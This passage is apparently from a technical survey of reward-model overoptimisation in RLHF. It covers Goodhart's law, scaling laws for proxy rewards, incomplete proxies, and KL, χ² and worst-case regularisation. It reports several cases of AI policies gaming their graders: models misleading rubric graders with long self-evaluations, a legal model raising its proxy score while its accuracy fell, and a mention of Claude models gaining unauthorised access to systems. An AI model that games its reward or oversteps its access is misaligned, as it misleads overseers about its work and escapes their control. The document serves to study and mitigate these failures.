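Their own cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons between responses. It scored 0.91 on the same XSTest responses. Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than their combined loss did, so the quality of the labels may matter more than the choice of loss. The classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, which limits safety compensation. If the average output is at most 0.05, no more than a tenth of responses can score above 0.5.

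Pandit and colleagues also replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximise J_R(π) − λ max(J_C(π) − d, 0)

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is R_max/ε, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε loses more to the penalty than it could gain in reward. The best policy therefore exceeds the limit by at most ε. In practice, λ is set to a moderate value by experiment, without calculating R_max, so the guarantee may allow a large excess. The paper acknowledges that, despite the method's name, the penalty applies to the average cost across responses and not to each response.

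On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the new cost model rated 106 of the new policy's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. But the new policy had trained against that cost model, so these ratings are an unreliable measure of its safety. People who compared the two policies on 1,172 prompts found a much smaller advantage, rating the new policy less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF less harmful in 455.

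Errors in the other direction, where the cost model misses real harm, are more dangerous. The new cost model rated 786 Safe RLHF responses as safe, but experts judged 72 of them (9.2%) unsafe. It also rated 898 responses from the policy trained against it as safe, and experts judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe. Training did not visibly steer the policy towards harmful responses that the cost model misses, at least at this strength of optimisation.

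## Why optimising a learned reward too hard makes things worse, and where to stop

Harder training might have pushed Pandit and colleagues' policy towards the harmful answers that their cost model missed. A learned score is usually most reliable on answers similar to those people judged to train it, and optimisation moves the policy away from such answers. Past some point, raising the score further lowers the true reward, which researchers call overoptimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

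### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true quality X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds independent noise Z with the same distribution. The winner is then partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with score x:

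E[X | score = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The final fraction is one half here, so half of the winner's score is luck. As n grows, the score exceeds the winner's quality by more and more, but the quality also keeps rising.

Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose a flaw in the scoring gives one answer in a thousand a score of 10, higher than practically any ordinary answer gets, but the true quality of that answer is −3.

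| n | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Winner's quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

A sample of ten answers has about a 1% chance of including an exploit, and a sample of a thousand has a 63% chance. An engineer who tested the score on a hundred random answers would probably miss the flaw.

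### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

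R(d) = d (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone by d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

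They attribute the fall mainly to the proxy failing on answers unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

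Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy reward. KL divergence is therefore not a universal measure of how hard a policy has been optimised, and a stopping point found with one method doesn't carry over to the other.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward, and the formula matched the results well.

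### Why the curve turns

The best policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference policy's answers:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(λ R̂(x, y))

A larger λ means stronger optimisation. Differentiating the average true reward with respect to λ gives

d/dλ E[R] = Cov(R̂, R)

where the covariance compares answers to the same prompt, drawn from the current policy. The true reward therefore rises as long as higher-scoring answers tend to be better among those the policy gives now. The peak comes where that stops being true.

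*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because adding a constant to the proxy leaves the covariance unchanged. It also notes that, as optimisation continues, the true reward can rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a closely related quantity to judge a proxy without reinforcement learning. It multiplies each answer's proxy advantage by its true advantage and averages over prompts. A positive result predicts that training will help at first, but not for how long, because the covariance changes as the policy changes.

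Accuracy on a fixed test set has the same limitation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in writing before giving a score. On validation data, they consistently beat models that give only a score, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy trained against them.

### Measurements from 2026

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

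The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, so an engineer watching it would have had little warning. Training software often reports an average per token, so the figure for a whole answer may be much larger.

Other models have exploited simpler flaws. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. When language models grade answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric, the policy can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that misled the graders by writing long evaluations of their own work.

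*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise, and checks whether the average bias grows during training. Measuring that growth requires a second set of scores for comparison. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has two judges, the one used in training and a stronger model from a different family, grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge shifts its score curve but doesn't widen the gap between the two curves over time, so a widening gap is a sign of overoptimisation. The stronger judge can still be wrong, and the test would miss any flaw that both judges share.

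Gao and colleagues left out the possibility that a policy might actively manipulate its proxy, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do so. They warned that their formulas might break down if policies began to do this. In a 2026 assessment of incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

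### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons make a proxy safer to optimise, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, they prove that

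gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so about 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of N normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2 log N) above average, which gives the second limit. The first limit applies because a policy within a KL divergence of K can't select much more strongly than by picking the best of e^K answers.

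The formula suggests letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the KL divergence and 40% more gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80.3% for one in √M. Peak reward clearly grows slowly with M, but the smallest proxy's results can't establish the exact form of that growth. The larger proxies favoured √log M more clearly.

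The result is less useful as a stopping rule than it looks, because nobody knows p for a real model. Without p, it can show how the KL limit should grow with more data but not where it should start. The experiments also used best-of-n sampling and reweighting instead of reinforcement learning, which increases KL divergence much faster. In the theoretical model, the proxy that nearly achieves the limit equals the expected true reward given the data. Optimising that proxy too hard wastes effort but does no harm on average, which isn't guaranteed for a neural network fitted to comparisons.

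### When the proxy leaves something out

A program that learns its reward only from data on ad revenue will not learn to optimise for anything else, however much data it gets. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that correctly represent some of the things people value and omit the rest. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes. People always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, and the proxy depends on fewer than L of them.

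If optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the proxy reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the program could still raise the proxy reward by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that is included.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100, but the proxy counts only ad revenue and the quality of engagement. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and community well-being:

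| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy helps at first because revenue and engagement quality really are in short supply. It does damage once they no longer are.

The loss here is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level u, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad.

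Suppose two attributes share a fixed resource, so raising one by a unit lowers the other by a unit, and the true value is −exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂). Each further unit lost from either attribute then lowers the true value by more than the last. At s₁ = s₂ = 0, the true value is −2. Optimising a proxy that counts only s₁ moves units from s₂ to s₁, which lowers the true value to about −20 after three units and −148 after five. If the true value were s₁ + s₂, the second condition would fail and moving units would do no harm.

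The first of their two main remedies is to hold every omitted attribute at its current level while the program improves the others. If the proxy matches the true value at those levels, any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. These constraints are difficult to set because designers would have to identify and protect the attributes they failed to include.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommender, that is 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.17 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.08 for the other two attributes, so the proxy includes the right pair. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designer should stop.

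In general, a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement near the current state, as long as the program doesn't needlessly destroy resources. The designer must replace the proxy before the program moves too far, so the program must not change the world faster than people can react, or interfere when they revise the proxy. Combining the two remedies works even better. With diminishing returns, if the designer repeatedly trades the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one while holding the rest fixed, the process converges to the best possible state.

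This requires the designer to know how much each attribute currently matters, including ones like community well-being that are hard to measure. People might notice that well-being has become scarce even if they can't measure it, but the theorem applies only if they notice in time.

### Training up to a score and no further

Engineers may be able to find the value at which a score stops tracking quality, even if they don't know what the score leaves out. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this value the score's proxy point and uses it as the threshold for a constraint on the reward itself.

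GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained to write the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. Each line it wrote received two scores. METEOR measures how closely the words and phrasing match the line a person wrote. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

The experiment's true reward was the average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety. These were chosen so that Goodhart's law would hold, not to imitate human preferences, so the experiment tests whether constraints can prevent overoptimisation but can't show how common it is.

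When the researchers trained the model on either score alone, the true reward rose and then fell. The two scores are correlated, so training on one also changes the other, and the best combination differed from the two separate peaks. They found it by fitting a surface to the results of ten runs. The resulting thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. They then compared four ways to use them:

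| Method | What it maximises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each score at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the original model | Each score exactly at its proxy point |
| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the scores | Each score at or below its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the squared distances from the proxy points | None; fixed weights |

The first three use Lagrange multipliers. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it overshoots.

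μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest true reward, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end, perhaps because μ-PPO let the intent score drift above its proxy point. All-PPO did worse, apparently because its multipliers oscillated, as in the patrol task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The comparison was reasonably fair, since ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT also had ten runs for choosing their weights. ξ-PPO also remained more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. Moving the thresholds 10% up or down reduced the true reward.

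The intent threshold, an average of 0.48, requires more than half of the model's lines to have a different purpose from the human line. Matching the purpose is presumably not bad in itself. The harm comes from how training changes the text to get more matches, so the proxy point depends on the training method as well as the score. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n sampling. Engineers would therefore need to find new proxy points after changing the method.

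Like the cost limits in earlier sections, these limits apply only to averages, so a few answers can still exploit the scoring badly.

Finding proxy points requires some access to the true reward, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer with that access could simply stop training when quality starts to fall. Constraints are more useful when there are several scores, because each may stop being reliable at a different time. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run, using occasional checks of the true reward. This worked well with far less total training, but the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good answer.

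### How much information a safe objective needs

If nobody can check the true reward during training, the objective has to be good enough from the start. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's wishes such an objective must contain, and they compare two kinds of ignorance to answer this.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the true reward might choose a policy at random. The best average true reward such a policy can achieve is the contemporary value, V₀. In the energy grid example, V₀ is the value of running the grid as people do now, because a coding agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

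An agent might instead know its environment perfectly but pursue an objective unrelated to what people want. The best average true reward from any such objective is the primordial value, V_p, with standard deviation σ_p. Marklund and colleagues expect V_p to be far below V₀, since a very capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold V_s, which lies between V_p + σ_p/2 and V₀.

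The theorem gives the least number of bits that a fixed proxy must convey about the true reward if a fully informed agent is to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [V_s log(V_s/ε) + (1 − V_s) log((1 − V_s)/(1 − ε))], with ε = V_p + σ_p/2

The logarithms are to base 2, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that an agent who knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives.

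If V_s = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so learning that much would take at least 4 million comparisons. That is a lot but not impossible, and the text that a language model learns from contains far more information. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures by assuming that each outcome takes terabytes to specify and that millions or billions of outcomes are needed. But for the bracketed term to reach even one terabyte, ε would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on p.

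### Testing the assumptions

p is smallest when we treat every outcome as separate, with an independent true reward. In the grid example, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and almost no particular record is attainable. But people don't need to judge each record separately, because a record of a safe grid in rainy weather is about as good as one in sunny weather.

Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal rewards, and argue that p could stay just as small because similar outcomes should be equally attainable. That seems wrong for their own example. The agent can't change the weather, so it can attain at most one of those two records, yet it may nearly always be able to keep the grid safe. If so, p for the group is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a safe objective that is easy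 to write, though it doesn't prove that there is one.

The designer in the model also knows nothing about which outcomes are attainable, apart from what the true reward implies. Real designers know a lot about their environment, as Alice did about dirt and grass, and can focus on the outcomes likely to arise.

The theorem covers only objectives that reward outcomes. Designers can also reward or forbid actions, for instance by penalising any change to the simulator, or train a system to imitate people. But as Marklund and colleagues note, rewarding outcomes is how one could ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it. They also say their results apply to any objective from current industrial training. That claim is too strong, because when a reward model scores only the text of an answer, the outcome is the text itself. A language model can write any text, so p = 1 and the bound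 is again only a few bits. The danger is greater for agents whose rewards depend on distant effects of their actions.

An agent that knows its environment perfectly is an idealisation too, and this is where limits on capability come in. Instead of letting the agent pick the best policy for its proxy, Marklund and colleagues start from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and reweight it:

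P_λ(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(λ · proxy return of π)

With λ = 0, the agent achieves V₀. By the covariance formula, a small increase in λ raises the true return if proxy and true returns are positively correlated across the policies in P₀. Even a proxy with very little information can satisfy this condition, which is why some limited strength of optimisation beats V₀. The theorem doesn't give the size of this gain, which might be tiny with a poor proxy, so the claim that the right limit produces valuable outcomes also requires a reasonably good proxy.

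Engineers limit a system's capability by keeping its policy close to a trusted one or by stopping training early. Companies then usually deploy the system without further training, so it doesn't explicitly optimise its objective while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as if it were optimising that objective.

A fixed objective is the easiest assumption for designers to change, because they can collect new judgements as the policy improves and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Each doubling of k therefore adds the same amount, so the tenth round adds much less than the second. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

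How quickly a policy exploits each updated proxy reward depends on the feedback used to train the proxy. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updates brought the proxy back into line with a stronger expert model. But when the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimised every new version within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust to overoptimisation.

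## Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

When engineers can't collect new judgements as a policy improves, the most common safeguard is to leave the proxy reward unchanged and limit how far the policy moves from one they already trust. For a language model, the trusted policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate good answers. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that most practical systems subtract β times the KL divergence between the two policies from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best policy reweights the trusted policy's answers by exp(R̃/β), so it gives only the highest-scoring ones as β approaches zero.

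The protection depends heavily on β. Suppose a bad answer exploits a flaw in the proxy and scores 10 points more than every other answer, and the reference policy gives it one time in a million. With β = 1, the best policy gives the bad answer about 2% of the time, but with β = 0.5, it does so 99.8% of the time.

A strong penalty also holds back real improvements. *iADD* (2026), which studies image generators, found that a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation but performed worse than its own method without a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where it finds the reward model more accurate. This method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments.

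### How a policy can score highly at almost no distance

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good result when the proxy equals the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, for instance as 1/x³. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, it falls at least as fast as some exponential.

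Suppose the reference policy's score exceeds t with probability q. A new policy raises this probability to p = 10/t and otherwise leaves the relative frequencies of answers unchanged. The high scores alone then add at least 10 to its average, since they are all above t. The distance is

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL if q = 1/t³ | KL if q = e⁻ᵗ |
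|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same 10 points from ever rarer and more extreme answers, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With the light tail, extreme answers are so improbable that the divergence stays near 10. The same pattern holds for any larger number of points, so under a heavy tail no KL limit caps the score.

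If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy at almost no distance can't have a much higher true reward than the reference policy. The score can therefore rise without limit while the true reward gains nothing, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (The name is a little misleading, because the theorem predicts wasted optimisation and not necessarily harm.)

They prove that such policies exist but not that training finds them. They think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once the score is large, the way for a policy at the cap to raise it with the least divergence can be to make its rare exploits more extreme, even if its ordinary answers get worse.

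If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

It is a strong assumption that the proxy's error is independent of true quality. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of the mean, and scores all other answers exactly. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise. As the minimum score for selection rises, the average quality of the answers the program selects approaches only 1. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but the best of the middling answers are the most likely to get the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this sort of dependence explains why Gao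 and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Kwa and colleagues had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had the larger one also score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best sequence, which the chat model would almost never produce, scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points.

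Both findings are reassuring about these two models. But sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, and a better search might find higher scores. Engineers can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, though this creates a new error if the true reward has no such bounds. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the clipping limit.

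### A proxy that is right about ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues take a different approach and assume nothing about tails. They require only that the proxy and true rewards be correlated in the situations that the reference policy visits. For each reward, subtract the reference policy's average and divide by the standard deviation σ under its occupancy measure μ_ref. If Z̃ and Z are the resulting proxy and true rewards, the proxy is r-correlated when

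E[Z̃ Z] = r, with r > 0

where the average is over μ_ref. A reward model that fits well on the reference policy's behaviour satisfies this. If its average squared error there is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.8.

Outside those situations, the proxy can be wrong by any amount. In the traffic simulator, a policy trained only on average speed stops a self-driving car on the on-ramp permanently. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem doesn't show up in the correlation under normal driving.

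The distance in their theorem is the χ² divergence between occupancy measures:

χ² = Σₛₐ [μ_π(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a)]² / μ_ref(s, a)

Let g be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and G its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

To see why, we can write the proxy Z̃ as rZ plus a remainder that has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to the new one changes the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain g is therefore at most rG + √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

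If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.4 instead, the bound is (0.9 − 0.917)/0.4 = −0.04, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

Moving a shorter distance in the same direction can't make a negative bound positive. For example, if a coin toss at the start of each run chooses between the new policy and the reference policy, both g and √χ² are halved, so the bound moves halfway to zero but keeps its sign. A guarantee therefore requires a large proxy gain relative to the distance moved. With a correlation of 0.4, the ratio g/√χ² must exceed 0.917, and its maximum possible value is 1.

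In practice, the program maximises

J_R̃(π) − λ √χ², with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²)

For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The best choice under this objective is then the reference policy itself, which avoids reward hacking but improves neither reward.

### Measuring where the policy goes

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state, so it misses small differences that add up over time. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time acts much like it, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

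A small change in action probabilities can greatly change how long a policy spends in each state. Suppose a machine starts in a good state and can't return once it leaves. The reference policy leaves with probability 0.1% at each step, and the new policy with probability 0.2%. With γ = 0.999, the share of discounted time in the good state falls from 50% to 33%, although the KL divergence between the two policies' actions there is only 0.0004. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of action-based penalties shares this weakness. For any penalty in the family, at any scale, there is a problem in which a policy improves the penalised objective while its true reward falls.

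They use χ² because it penalises making rare outcomes more likely much more strongly than KL divergence does. If a policy raises an outcome's probability from one in a billion to 1%, as in the second row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is only 0.15 but χ² is about 100,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average score can't exceed the reference policy's by more than σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy. The trick behind catastrophic Goodhart therefore fails against a χ² limit as long as that standard deviation is finite.

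For a chatbot that gives one answer and receives one score, comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancy measures, so only the choice of divergence matters. The two comparisons differ for agents whose actions change what happens next.

Nobody can compute the occupancy measures of a complex policy exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They use its output to estimate the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, and subtract a multiple of this ratio from the reward at each step. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

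They tested it in five environments. Besides traffic and glucose control, these were a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, a small RLHF task, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs:

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL between actions | χ² between occupancies | Trained on true reward |
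|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking every time. In glucose control, the action-based KL penalty prevented the worst damage but did no better than the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulator, every method did far worse than training on the true reward.

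The evidence supports using occupancy measures more strongly than it supports using χ². Applying KL to occupancy measures gave −48.9 in glucose control, almost as good as χ², and a version that compared only states gave the best penalised result in the pandemic simulator (−10.24). In RLHF, the policies trained with χ² won a median of 52.8% of comparisons with the reference policy, against 51.5% for KL. The difference in reliability was bigger, since one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking and won only 12% of comparisons, while the worst χ² run won 52%.

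These figures also overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose each λ by checking the true reward, which an engineer can't do when that reward is unknown.

### Optimising against the worst reward that fits

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The approach resembles the cautious planning in inverse reward design, but the candidate reward functions come from an assumed correlation instead of a model of the designer.

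The worst case has a simple formula:

G ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

We can derive it by treating the rewards and the policy change as vectors. The standardised true reward has length 1, with a component r along the proxy and a component √(1 − r²) perpendicular to it. The change from the reference policy to the new one has length √χ², with a component g along the proxy and a component √(χ² − g²) perpendicular to it. In the worst case, the true reward's perpendicular component points in the opposite direction to the policy change's.

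With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.72 − 0.6 × 0.436, or about 0.46, compared with 0.375 under the old bound. No better bound is possible from the correlation alone. With a correlation of 0.4, both bounds give about −0.04. Both formulas equal zero when g = √((1 − r²) χ²), so the new bound can guarantee a larger gain, but it never guarantees an improvement for a policy where the old bound could not.

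Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The table gives the true reward, followed by the estimated gain under the worst reward at the assumed correlation:

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004; 0 | −666; −19,600 | −750; −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0; 0 | −12.8; −5.3 million | −11.0; −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7; 0 | −49.7; −27.5 | −48.2; −1.7 |
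| RLHF | 16.0; 0 | 16.5; −1.84 | 16.3; −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0; 0 | 9.1; −1.51 | 8.2; −1.37 |

The max-min policies had a higher true reward than the reference policy in all five environments and a far better worst case than ORPO, but ORPO had a higher true reward than they did in three of the five. The max-min policies all had negative worst-case gains. The reference policy's worst-case gain is zero by definition, so they did worse than it on their own training objective. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any of their improvements in true reward over the reference policy.

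The set of possible rewards includes many that no designer would intend, so a second version restricts it to weighted sums of known features, where only the weights vary. This version achieved a higher true reward than the basic one in traffic (−675) and in the pandemic simulator (−9.9). The worst-case weights also show which features a policy neglects. In traffic, nearly all the weight against the basic max-min policy fell on the gap between cars, so an engineer would know to check that part of the proxy first.

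### Guessing the correlation

Both methods need a value for r, and a bad guess can produce a policy much worse than the reference policy. In glucose control, the max-min policy had a true reward of −169.3 thousand with r = 0.1 and −33.3 thousand with r = 0.8, compared with −79.7 thousand for the reference policy. Every value up to 0.6 gave a worse result than the reference policy. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a better one.

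Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most cautious option is to keep the reference policy, and the trained policies were much worse than the reference policy. The training probably failed to find good solutions to its objective.

The assumed correlation, r, was chosen for each environment by looking for the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but worst-case returns calculated under different values of r are not comparable. For a policy with a positive proxy gain, assuming a higher r improves the worst case even if the policy stays the same.

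Another option is to calculate the correlation from people's judgements of the true reward in a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If 100 judgements give a correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end in the example reduces the guaranteed gain from 0.46 to 0.34. The interval assumes independent samples, but successive steps of one run are not independent.

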